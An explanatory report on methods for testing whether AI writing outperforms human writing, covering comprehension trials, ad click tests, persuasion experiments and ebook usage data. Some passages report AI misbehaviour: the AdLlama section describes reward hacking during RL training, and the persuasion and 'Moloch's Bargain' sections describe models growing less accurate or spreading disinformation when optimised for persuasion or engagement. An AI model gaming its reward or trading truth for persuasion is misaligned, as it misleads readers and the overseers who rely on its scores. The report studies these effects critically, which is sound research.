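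One model receives a criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and labels texts yes or no. A second model sees only the texts and labels, and writes the rule it thinks produced the labels. The researchers apply both rules to new texts and measure how much information one set of labels gives about the other, in bits. If half the labels are yes and the two rules agree on 90% of the new texts, the score is 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. If they agree on 50%, the score is 0. Agreement on 10% would also score 0.53, because a reversed rule is just as informative. The researchers therefore check accuracy as well.

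They repeated this with 14 models of different sizes and plotted the scores against the models' general ability. For comparison, they used simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

| Result | Criteria | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Already reaches the reference level | 321 | A joke's set-up and punchline |
| Still improving in the most capable models | 884 | Coherent worldbuilding; a scene with an objective, conflict and change |
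| Levels off below the reference level | 65 | Comic voice; a community's in-jokes |

The 65 criteria that levelled off often depend on who wrote a text and for whom. None of them reached the reference level with more labelled texts or with GPT-5.6, which was far more capable than the 14 models. The prediction that stronger models will be able to convey 884 of the criteria is an extrapolation. The boundaries between the groups are also uncertain. When the researchers resampled their data, 163 of the 1,270 criteria had less than a 60% chance of staying in the same group.

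People often agree about the criteria that models can't convey. Spangher and colleagues found published measurements of human agreement for 37 of these 65 criteria, and agreement was moderate or high for 28 of them (76%). In one study, trained annotators reached a kappa of 0.72 on whom a dark joke targets, but another study found a kappa of only 0.19 on the originality of a joke's premise. For criteria that models could already convey or were getting better at conveying, people agreed poorly on 53% of those with published measurements, including how much a joke makes people laugh. These percentages are rough because the published studies used other texts and sometimes slightly different definitions.

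A tester therefore can't assume that readers share a criterion just because models apply it consistently. The experiment also didn't check whether the first model interpreted the criterion correctly. If it treated long sentences as comic voice, the second model could still recover that rule perfectly. For a quality like voice, asking experienced readers directly may work better than writing a longer definition for an LLM judge.

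### What confirmed flaws can show

A model that finds flaws in a text and points to them can help readers judge much more than they could alone. Suppose doctors are evenly split between two leaflets, and the model shows that one gives the chance of illness as one in two when it is one in eleven. Doctors who missed the error can check it against the screening figures in a minute, without trusting the model. The same method could show that a system's novel is more consistent in its facts than any human novel of similar length, even if no reader could have found all the errors unaided.

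That comparison is fair only if the model searches both novels equally hard. Finding no errors is weak evidence that a novel has none unless the model reliably finds errors that a tester has planted. In early 2025, almost all the models in *Finding Flawed Fictions* performed close to chance on stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, so it would have meant very little if one of them had found no errors.

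Readers still have to decide how much a confirmed flaw matters. Dr Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in *A Study in Scarlet* and in his leg in *The Sign of the Four*. Anyone can confirm the inconsistency by comparing two passages, but few readers think much less of the books for it.

An absence of flaws is weak evidence of excellence because it is easy to achieve. A story in which a man waits for a bus, and the bus comes, has no contradictions and leaves no expectation unmet. A writer who attempts less has fewer chances to go wrong, so training a model only to avoid flaws could make its stories duller. Counting flaws also cannot show which of two flawless stories is better, and the best system and the best human writer may well both produce stories with almost no flaws.

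A model can also point out merits, such as a last line that echoes the first or a pattern in a minor character's lies. Readers can confirm that these features are there, but they still have to judge whether they make the story better. A rubric written in advance may give no credit for such merits because, as *Creative Quality Alignment* points out, good creative work can have value that no evaluator anticipated. It may even count a merit as a fault. A rubric that required a clear order of events would have marked down *The Sound and the Fury*, whose first narrator moves between decades without warning.

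## Testing whether readers understand more

Checking the hospital's leaflet against the screening figures can confirm that it states the risk correctly, but patients may still misunderstand it. To find out, the hospital has to ask them questions that have right answers. For explanatory prose, such questions are the closest thing to a verifier because nobody has to judge the writing. Better scores would support a claim about the writing's effect on readers.

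### How to run the test

The tester first lists the facts that every version must convey, such as the risk and the need for a follow-up appointment, and sets a maximum length. Someone who has seen this list but none of the versions writes the questions. The tester then randomly assigns each reader one version, so that any difference in what the groups already know is due to chance, and compares the groups' average scores.

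A longer text may score better just because people spend more time on it. If patients spend four minutes on one leaflet and two on another, the tester should report both times or repeat the test with the same time limit for everyone. Asking new questions a week later, without the leaflet, also helps, because a patient who knew a figure right after reading may have forgotten it by the time a doctor offers further tests.

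### Google's study of simplified text

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google test of this kind with 4,563 adults. The researchers first developed a prompt that told Gemini 1.5 Flash to simplify a text without losing information. Over 824 rounds, other Gemini models scored the simplified texts for readability and errors and then revised the prompt.

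The researchers then chose 31 passages in six subjects, including medical papers, leases and literature. They wrote two five-option multiple-choice questions for each passage without seeing the simplified versions. Each participant read passages from one subject, in which they had no educational background. Some saw the original passages, some the simplified ones and some both. In each group, some could look back at the text while answering and others could not.

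Among readers who could look back at the passage, those given the original answered 44.3% of the questions correctly and those given the simplified version answered 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). Some correct answers were presumably guesses, and a random guess had a one-in-five chance of being right. If everyone who didn't know an answer guessed at random, the share of answers that readers knew rose from about 30% to 35%.

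| Subject | Passages | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical papers from PubMed | 5 | 14.6 |
| Personal finance and economics | 7 | 5.5 |
| Aerospace and computer science | 4 | 3.8 |
| Law | 5 | 3.5 |
| Biology and literature/philosophy, combined (estimate) | 10 | about −2 |

The last row is an estimate because Guidroz and colleagues don't state the figures for those two subjects in their text. Averaged across all the readers, the other four gains alone would exceed the overall gain of 3.9 points, so scores in the remaining two must have fallen slightly. A fall this small could easily be due to chance, and so could the gains in law and computing if their confidence intervals are about as wide as the one for medical papers, which extends six points either way.

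The medical result is clearly positive, but nearly two-thirds of the gain comes from three of the ten questions, on which correct answers rose by 38, 28 and 28 points. Readers of one original passage had to work out what happens in a lung disease from a sentence ending "gas exchange is impaired", while those given the simplified version read that the lungs "cannot exchange gases properly".

Scores were up to about nine points lower when readers couldn't look back at the text, but those who read the simplified passages still scored roughly four points higher than those who read the originals. The gain therefore doesn't come only from making answers easier to find. These readers answered straight after reading, so the study doesn't show what they would have remembered a week later.

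Readers also rated the simplified passages 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale and were 0.24 points more confident in their answers. Confidence rose significantly even in biology and literature, where scores apparently didn't improve. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension.

### Beating the original text

No human editor rewrote the passages, so these results don't show that Gemini explains things better than people do. Specialists write medical papers for other specialists, and a good editor might have raised the scores more than Gemini did. People have known for decades how to make texts easier to learn from. *Designing learnable texts* (1999) reviews experiments in which researchers revised texts using a theory of how readers process them, and concludes that adding missing connections between ideas improves learning.

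The size of a gain also depends on how hard the original was. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries* describes a study by Kumar and colleagues in which 553 adults read hospital discharge notes, two in the original and two that GPT-4 had put into plain language. Plain language raised scores on four questions by 1.2 points, or 30 percentage points. That is nearly eight times Google's gain, but doctors' notes are full of abbreviations and may leave more room for improvement, so the difference doesn't show that GPT-4 wrote better than Gemini. Nearly half of the people who enrolled also did not finish, and those who dropped out tended to have less education.

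### Models against human rewrites

A few studies have compared models' explanations with ones people wrote for the public. Most use the plain-language summaries published alongside technical abstracts by scientific journals and by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence.

In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) compared human summaries of 50 medical abstracts with six GPT-4 summaries of each. The 150 participants, recruited online, rated the two kinds about equally but answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human ones. GPT-4's summaries had scored as easier on standard readability formulas, which mostly count syllables and sentence lengths. The amount of text participants could write down from memory did not differ significantly between the two kinds. Llama 3 wrote the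 multiple-choice questions, which would have favored the human summaries if it worked from them. GPT-4 is also an old model now.

A larger trial, *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews* (Devane, Pope and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned readers to either three published Cochrane summaries or three that ChatGPT had helped to write. The 453 readers in the analysis answered 89.0% of questions correctly after the human summaries and 88.9% after the AI-assisted ones. The confidence interval rules out a difference of more than about two percentage points in either direction. People had checked the AI-assisted summaries before the trial and corrected errors in the numbers, so the result applies to ChatGPT working with a careful human.

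*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for a model. Fifty people each read three published Cochrane summaries. They then asked a chatbot at least three questions about each of three other studies, and GPT-5.2 wrote them a personal summary based on the conversation. Their average score was 9.03 with the published summaries and 9.83 with the personal ones (confidence interval for the difference 0.21 to 1.39).

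The personal summaries may account for only part of the higher scores, because readers had already discussed the study with the chatbot before they read one. They also always read the published summaries first, so they had more practice when they reached the personal ones. Chan and colleagues argue that practice is an unlikely explanation, since scores jumped when the format changed and did not rise steadily before or after. A fair human comparison would be a doctor or editor who could also answer each reader's questions before writing.

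The published summaries may not be a very demanding comparison either, because the researchers who carried out the review usually write them. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) had two members of a Cochrane editorial group check 18 published summaries against Cochrane's guidance. The published summaries explained the limitations of the evidence well enough in only 36% of assessments, compared with 64% for ChatGPT's versions. The editors were also co-authors of the study, but they didn't know who had written each summary. The study collected opinions of the summaries and didn't test what readers learned from them.

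### A test against the best human editors

Testing a claim that a system explains better than any human would require much stronger opponents. For example, 20 experienced plain-language editors could each rewrite the same 40 medical texts, using the same list of facts and length limit as the system. They could try out drafts on patients, and there would be a large prize for the version of each text that readers understood best.

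In the first round, readers answer questions about the human versions, and the version of each text whose readers score highest advances to the second round. If 50 people read each of the 800 versions and each person reads ten different texts, this round requires 4,000 readers. In the second round, new readers receive either the winning human versions or the system's. Together, the winning human versions are close to Cunningham's composite of the best humans. The second round also needs new questions, because a version may have won partly by happening to suit the first set.

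The developer should state in advance how large a lead must be to count. If the margin is two percentage points, the whole confidence interval must lie above two. Google's gain was statistically significant but would fail this test because its interval starts at 1.6.

The width of that interval suggests that individual readers' scores had a standard deviation of about 23 points. If scores vary as much in the new test and the system's true lead is five points, each side needs about 1,300 readers in the second round for a 90% chance of clearing the margin. This calculation accounts only for differences between readers. The system may also do better on some texts than on others, so the test needs 40 texts, not just the hospital's leaflet.

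Devane and colleagues also set a margin, but they used it to test whether AI-assisted summaries were not much worse than human ones, allowing a shortfall of up to ten points. Passing such a test can show that a system is good enough to use, but it isn't evidence that the system is better. They published the trial's protocol (Devane, Pope and colleagues, 2025) two months before the trial, which makes it harder to change the rules after seeing the results.

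### When scores mislead

Some readers can answer the questions without reading the text, because they may already know the subject or the wrong options may be implausible. This makes the difference between two versions look smaller than it is, since neither version can improve answers that readers would have got right anyway. A tester can measure this effect by giving the questions to a group that sees no text. None of Google's six groups answered without a text, so we don't know how much of the 44.3% came from reading.

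Comprehension scores can also be too close to the maximum to show a difference. In Devane and colleagues' study, participants were only 11 points short of a perfect score after reading the human summaries. The participants had also rated their own English reading at seven out of ten or higher, and people who struggle to read might have found one kind of summary much clearer. A tester should try out the questions first and keep those that about half the readers get wrong after reading a good human version.

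A text can become easier because the writer has left out the hard parts. If a leaflet doesn't mention false positives, patients have less to confuse them and may do better on questions about everything else. Questions based on the full list of facts would expose the omission, but they can't cover every distortion. The lung-disease passage in Google's study described the condition as "increasingly recognized", which may only mean that doctors diagnose it more often. Gemini changed this to "becoming more common". Readers of Gemini's version did far better on the question about the lungs, but they may have come away with a false belief that no question tested.

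Such errors matter more when patients act on what they read. In *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026) combined 38 studies of reports on scans and X-rays. They estimated an error rate of 7.2% in the simplified reports, and 0.9% for errors that could matter clinically. Adapting a text to its reader can add errors. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a profile of the reader, the share of its added explanations that were supported by medical literature fell from 64% to 51%, as judged by GPT-5.2 itself. Someone with medical knowledge therefore has to check every version, whether a person or a model wrote it, in addition to the comprehension test.

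Another risk is that the writer tailors the text to the questions. If a leaflet printed "one in eleven" in large type at the top of every page, its readers would do very well on the hospital's question but might have no idea why the figure is so low. The writer should therefore never see the questions, and a developer shouldn't train a system on questions like those in the final test. Some questions should also require readers to apply what they learned. For example, the hospital could describe a different disease and a different test, and ask whether most people who test positive would be ill, which a patient who has only memorised a number can't answer.

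Finally, testers may mistake a feeling of understanding for actual understanding. Patients in the studies that Alabed and colleagues combined rated simplified radiology reports 4.04 out of 5 for understandability and the originals 2.16, but these ratings don't show whether patients knew what was wrong with them. *Redefining Simplicity* (2025) reports that people often preferred GPT-4o's simplifications to human ones, which also doesn't show that they understood them better.

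The evidence is mixed on how well such ratings track comprehension. Chan and colleagues found almost no correlation, but with only 50 readers they could have missed a modest one. In the more carefully filtered part of Guo and colleagues' data, readers who gave higher ratings scored somewhat better on the questions. For example, an accuracy rating one standard deviation higher went with a score about five percentage points higher. Ratings may therefore help to sort drafts, but the same participants rated human and GPT-4 summaries alike even though they learned more from the human ones.

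### Simulated readers

Several thousand readers are expensive, so a developer might ask language models to play them. The obvious difficulty is that models understand too much.

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils who had taken reading tests. The pupils got 68.7% of the answers right. Six models, told to answer as a typical ten- or eleven-year-old who might make mistakes, got between 95.6% and 98.5%. Random guessing got 37.8%, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was. More capable models were generally worse at imitating the pupils.

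Balog and Bakken then limited the model's memory by having it pick a small number of statements from the text and answer from those alone. This brought its scores considerably closer to the pupils', but a simulated reader can make as many mistakes as a child for different reasons. A child may stumble over a long word, while the model fails because it didn't keep the relevant statement.

According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), models that simulate readers can preserve much of the order of difficulty of test questions, though this varies widely between tests. They are much worse at predicting which questions separate strong readers from weak ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, tried 42 models on 793 questions from Cambridge English reading tests,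 and the best method's predictions had a correlation of only 0.231 with the results from real candidates. That correlation came mostly from differences between the models. Telling a model to act as a weaker or stronger reader didn't reliably make it answer like one.

Before using simulated readers to compare explanations, a tester would have to show that they predict how people's understanding differs between versions of the same text. Matching people's average score isn't enough, and a simulated reader that scores 97% on every version doesn't show which is clearer. Guidroz and colleagues' 62 questions would make a good trial, since the simulation should predict which answers improved with simplification and which got worse. It should also identify the human summaries in Guo and colleagues' experiment as the ones readers understood better, which ratings and readability formulas failed to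 do.

Guo and colleagues report a mildly encouraging result. Of the ten automatic measures of summary quality they checked, only QAEval, in which a model tries to answer questions using the summary, significantly predicted readers' scores. The effect was small, with a difference of one standard deviation in QAEval predicting a difference of about four percentage points in readers' scores. Even a simulation that passed all these checks would have passed them only on existing texts. A system trained to score well on it could find wording that helps simulated readers but not real ones, so the final comparison still needs people.

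### Poems and novels

A comprehension test suits the leaflet because the hospital wants patients to know certain things, and any wording that achieves this will do. In fiction, the wording is much of what readers want. *Pride and Prejudice* begins by calling it "a truth universally acknowledged" that a rich single man must want a wife. A simplified version might say that people often expect rich single men to marry. Its readers would miss the joke but would probably do just as well on a question about what the neighbours expect.

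Readers need to follow a story to enjoy it, and a few questions can show when they have lost track of a detective novel's plot. But they would answer plot questions better after reading a summary than after reading most great novels, and the summary would take far less time to read. Deeper questions, about irony or a character's motives, often have no agreed answer. In Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw*, a governess sees ghosts that may be real or imagined, and critics have argued over which for more than a century. Readers who noticed that the story supports both would lose marks on a test that accepted only one answer.

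## Testing what readers do: clicks and changed opinions

Some writing is meant to make people act. An advertisement should sell something, a fundraising letter should bring in donations, and the hospital's leaflet should get patients to their follow-up appointments. A tester can measure this by randomly assigning each reader one version, as in a comprehension test, and then counting how many people in each group act. Companies call this an A/B test.

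Such tests can support a claim about effect, but they need many views because most people who see an advertisement do nothing. If one version gets clicks on 3.1% of views and another on 3.3%, the tester needs about 160,000 views of each for a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

### Training a model on clicks

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that Meta trained to write advertisements. An advertiser types in a text and the model suggests variations, which the advertiser can edit or ignore. The advertiser can run up to five versions.

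Meta already had suitable training data, because advertisers often write several texts for one advertisement. These versions share an image, a title and a target audience, so any difference in their click-through rates (the share of views that lead to a click) should come from the text. The researchers made about 7 million pairs of such versions, marked the text in each pair with the higher rate as preferred, and trained a reward model on them. They also trained a model to predict each text's click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

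The reward model picked the text with the higher click rate in only about 57% of new pairs. Some of its apparent errors were probably errors in the data. Meta accepted texts with as few as 2,000 views. At 2,000 views each, a text with a true click rate of 3.3% would beat one with a true rate of 3.1% only about 64% of the time. Facebook also automatically looks for the version that does best, so two versions may have reached somewhat different people.

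The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes texts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write texts that score well. The training maximised

reward score − β × (distance from the starting model) − α × (length in tokens)

where β and α set the strength of the two penalties. The length penalty was necessary because the model otherwise tended to write texts that were too long. Even with both penalties, the scores kept rising after the texts had started to become repetitive or irrelevant, which is reward hacking. To choose a version from before this happened, the researchers used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgments. So even a model trained on behaviour needed some human raters.

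### What the 6.7% gain compares

In a ten-week test in 2024, Meta gave AdLlama to about half of 34,849 American advertisers and an older model to the rest. AdLlama raised the click-through rate from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7% (p = 0.0296), or about two extra clicks per 1,000 views. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13.2% for the relative gain, so the true effect could be tiny or twice the estimate.

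The 6.7% figure adjusts for differences between advertisers, such as their earlier click-through rates. Without that adjustment, the rates were 3.04% (confidence interval 2.82% to 3.26%) for the older model and 3.44% (3.27% to 3.60%) for AdLlama, a relative gain of 13%. Both estimates favour AdLlama, but they differ enough that the size of the gain is uncertain.

The older model had learned to imitate example texts written by a larger model and paid contractors. The test is therefore good evidence that training on clicks can improve on imitation, at least for a small model. It can't show that AdLlama writes better advertisements than people, because no group of advertisers received texts from the best human copywriters.

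The advertisers' choices also affected the result. Those with AdLlama created an average of 19.9 variations each, compared with 16.8 for the others. Since Facebook favours the variations that perform best, having more of them to choose from could raise the click-through rate even if AdLlama's average text was no better.

Clicks are also only a proxy for purchases, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. They used clicks because purchases are rare, which makes the purchase rate much noisier. But a misleading advertisement, such as one that seemed to promise free wine, would get many clicks and very few sales.

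### Tests against professional copywriters

Chicago Booth's *AI Is Coming for the Marketing Department* describes three two-week trials by Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu at Wine Access, an online shop that emails its customers twice a day about a single wine. One group of customers received emails written by the company's three staff writers, who spent about three hours on each. A second group received AI emails based on the same facts about the wine, and a third received AI drafts edited by a person. AEA RCT Registry's *LLMs and e-mail marketing*, the registration of the first trial, lists 9,000 customers for each of these groups, with purchases and profits rather than clicks as the main outcomes.

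The three kinds of email generally did equally well. In two trials, the AI was a model trained on the company's most successful emails, and its emails did roughly as well as the writers'. In the other trial, the emails Claude wrote from a simple prompt brought in significantly more gross profit on the advertised wines than the writers' emails did, a projected $5.5 million a year compared with about $5 million.

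This is narrow support for an effect claim. Two weeks of emails cover only about 28 wines, and Claude's lead comes from a single trial. The three writers were experienced professionals, but nobody had picked them as the best available. In one of the trials with the specially trained model, a writer also reviewed the AI emails, according to a second Chicago Booth article.

The similar results may also mean that wording hardly affects sales when the wine and its price are the same. To test this, the researchers could have sent another group only the wine's name, price and tasting notes. If those customers had bought just as much, the similar results would be weak evidence that Claude and the staff write equally well.

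Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, also found no advantage for AI. They placed advertisements on the social network X, some made by pairs of people and some by people working with an AI. The ads received nearly five million views and 7,546 clicks, with no overall difference between the two kinds of team. An AI rater had given the human-AI teams' ads higher scores for their text and for how likely people were to click.

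### Persuasion against debaters and canvassers

The evidence that AI has an advantage over experts is much stronger for political persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. People then had a text conversation with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, without being told which it was, and rated their agreement again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political.

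The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had each reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament. Four were world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. They earned more if they were more persuasive, with a top prize of £1,000. Most later returned for coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations.

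| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All of AI's leads are statistically significant. The researchers also looked for individuals who beat AI. The best human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. Individual estimates are rough, because each debater had only about 18 conversations in the first study and the method pulls extreme results towards the group average. But a second analysis without that pull also found no more people ahead of AI than chance would produce.

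AI did even better at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Claude increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers. However, canvassers usually talk to people in person, so they may be less persuasive in a typed conversation.

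These results support the claim that AI changes people's opinions more than expert humans do in live text conversations. They are weaker evidence that AI writes more persuasively, because its advantage seems to come from speed and volume. AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points.

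The author of an essay or a fundraising letter can spend days on it, but the debaters couldn't paste in prepared text or even type while waiting for a reply. A test of persuasive writing would give them a week to write 500 words, then compare the effect on readers with that of 500 words written by a system.

There is less evidence about single texts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 200-word messages by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 changed opinions by about 7 points, and that conversations with the same models were 41% and 52% more persuasive. The study didn't compare the models with human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and concluded that language models can match people, depending on how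 they are used. This doesn't show that a model beats the best persuasive writers, because the comparison was with people in general.

### Persuasion and accuracy

A text can be more persuasive but less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 76,977 people talked to 19 models about 707 political issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. The most persuasive instruction, to argue with facts and evidence, changed opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But with that instruction, 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

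Choosing replies for persuasiveness had a similar effect. The researchers trained a reward model to predict changes in opinion and used it to pick the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. For two Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

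The false claims may be a by-product of making many claims, rather than the reason the models persuade. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, though, inaccurate claims had no detectable extra effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. If false claims are only a by-product, a developer could insist on accuracy without losing much persuasiveness.

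### *Moloch's Bargain*

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the social media task, a model wrote posts about news articles, with instructions to get as many likes as possible while staying faithful to the facts. GPT-4o-mini played 20 characters, who each chose which of two posts to like. The researchers then trained the writing model on the posts that most characters preferred. In one version, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments.

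The paper reports that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, but the two percentages measure different things. One of the models, Qwen, won 57.5% of contests against its untrained version, 7.5 percentage points above an even split. The share of its posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, a relative increase of 188.6% but an absolute increase of about three percentage points. For the 1,024 test articles, that means about 49 posts with disinformation instead of 17.

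"Disinformation" here means that GPT-4o found a number or other quantitative claim in the post that wasn't in the article. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the post reported 80. By this definition, a correct figure from another source counts as disinformation, but an invented quotation doesn't. People checked GPT-4o's labels on only 20 posts and disagreed with two. Twenty posts are too few to show how reliable the labels are when only a few posts in a hundred count as disinformation.

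This was also the largest increase in the study. With the same training, the other model, Llama, gained 2.4 points of engagement, while its disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% of posts. When El and Zou replaced the characters with simple demographic profiles, Qwen's disinformation rose by 77% and Llama's hardly changed. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign statements increased more consistently across both models and both kinds of audience.

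The simulated audience may also respond differently from real people. One of the 20 characters was apparently Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and none of them could look up a suspicious figure. El and Zou did test Llama's sales pitches on people, who chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. But participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, and the social media posts weren't tested on people. The study is good evidence that training for approval can make a model less truthful, but not that more engaging posts usually contain more falsehoods.

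### When the action is the purpose

A count of clicks, donations or signatures is hard to dispute, but it measures the quality of a text only if the text's purpose is to produce that action. Even the hospital's leaflet doesn't quite meet this condition. A version that left out the one-in-eleven figure and warned every reader of a deadly disease might bring more people to follow-up appointments than an honest leaflet, but it would also frighten ten healthy people for every one who was ill.

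Changing readers' opinions to match the author's is an even worse measure of an essay's quality. By that measure, an essay for nuclear power and one against it could both be excellent, and someone who read both might end up with the opinion they started with. It would also underrate some of the best essays, which leave readers less certain than before.

It is hard to name an action that fiction is meant to produce. Someone who spends twenty minutes on a page may be absorbed or confused. People usually buy a book before they have read it. A serial that ends every chapter on a cliffhanger will keep people reading, but they may still feel at the end that they wasted their time.

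Testers also can't assume that a text that succeeds on one measure will succeed on another. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. In their second study, conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures.

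Across 15 combinations of model and instruction in their first study, effects on attitudes and effects on signing were almost uncorrelated (0.05). With so few combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so attitudes might still predict actions moderately well. But a developer that claims its letters get more signatures should count signatures.

### Accuracy checks and later measurements

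One remedy is to count actions only for texts that pass a check for accuracy. In a trial like the one at Wine Access, an independent fact-checker could read every email before it went out, so that neither the writers nor the AI could sell more wine by inventing things about it. Telling a model to be truthful isn't enough, since El and Zou's models made false claims despite such instructions. Developers can also subtract points for false claims during training, as Meta did for length.

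A fact-checker can miss a misleading text. One of El and Zou's trained models advertised a watch case as made from "high-quality materials", which nobody could prove false. The frightening leaflet might also contain no false sentence. The hospital could catch it by testing what patients understood as well as counting appointments, and rejecting any version that left patients with a wrong idea of their risk.

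Another remedy is to measure again later. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had talked to debaters, canvassers and AI, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI still led, but by only 1.5 points. In the fundraising study, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

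Short-term gains in marketing may fade too. *Generative AI in Email Marketing* (2025) reports on experiments with more than a million customers of a video game company. AI-revised emails got up to 22% more opens and up to 20% more clicks, but their effects on customer retention varied. Even a lasting effect isn't necessarily good, because people can hold a false belief for years.

Testers can also ask readers, a week or a month later, whether the text was worth their time and whether they are glad they acted on it. The delay gives people time to drink the wine or finish the serial. It won't reliably expose false claims, because readers often don't notice them. In the contest with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. So testers should tell readers about any errors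 before asking whether they are still glad they acted on the text.

The tester should put these questions to everyone who received the text, not only to those who acted. Suppose each version of a wine email goes to 9,000 customers. The plain version sells to 100 of them, and 90 are satisfied a month later. The exciting version sells to 200, and 120 are satisfied. The exciting version produces 30 more satisfied buyers but also 70 more disappointed ones, and the share who are satisfied falls from 90% to 60%. Somebody has to decide before the test starts how much a disappointed buyer should count against a satisfied one.

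## Reading quality from sales, ratings and lasting readership

Blind tests of fiction mostly use excerpts or very short stories. Amazon's customers read whole novels, and since 2023 many of the books on sale there have contained AI text. Customers' purchases and ratings might therefore show how good AI writing is over a full book. So far, AI books have sold less than human ones, even though ordinary readers preferred AI prose in several blind tests. Several things besides the quality of the writing could explain this.

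### Measuring how much people use a book

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, studied the ten million ebooks released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. Monthly releases rose from about 100,000 to more than 300,000 over that time. The researchers ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen titles through the AI detector Pangram and counted a book as AI if Pangram found any AI text. The AI share of new books was close to zero until 2022, then averaged 23% in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 53% in 2025.

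The researchers had no sales figures for these books, so they estimated how many people had used each one from its number of customer ratings. Older books have had longer to collect ratings. To correct for this, the researchers recorded each book's total in February and April 2026, calculated how fast totals grow at each age, and projected every book's total to six years after release. For example, if books usually have 40% of their six-year total after one year, a year-old book with 20 ratings would count as having 50.

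In a separate set of ebooks with estimated sales, the correlation between ratings and sales (both on a log scale) was nearly 0.4 a month after publication and 0.6 after about seven months. So ratings are good enough for comparing thousands of books, but a poor guide to which of two books sold more. Reimers and Waldfogel define quality as whatever makes people buy a book, which is much broader than good writing. In the newest version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, they changed "quality" in the title to "usage".

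### A lower average but more moderately popular books

Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI books had 61% fewer projected ratings than human books of the same category and month. The AI books also had worse sales ranks and an average star rating that was 0.2 lower. Average usage of new books fell after 2022 because AI books made up a growing share of them. The number of human books and their usage stayed about the same.

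The number of popular books can rise while average readership falls. Suppose a category gets 1,000 new books a month and 100 of them, or 10%, find at least 500 readers. If releases triple and the share drops to 5%, 150 books find that many readers. The 150th most-read book, which used to have fewer than 500 readers, now has at least 500.

In the January version of Reimers and Waldfogel's paper, the top 1,000 monthly releases in each Amazon category had higher usage than before, but the top 100 did not. In the May revision, which used newer ratings, they found no detectable gain in the top 200 and clear gains further down. They also estimated that AI books added about 7% to the benefit readers got from the books of 2025, although more than half of that year's books contained AI text.

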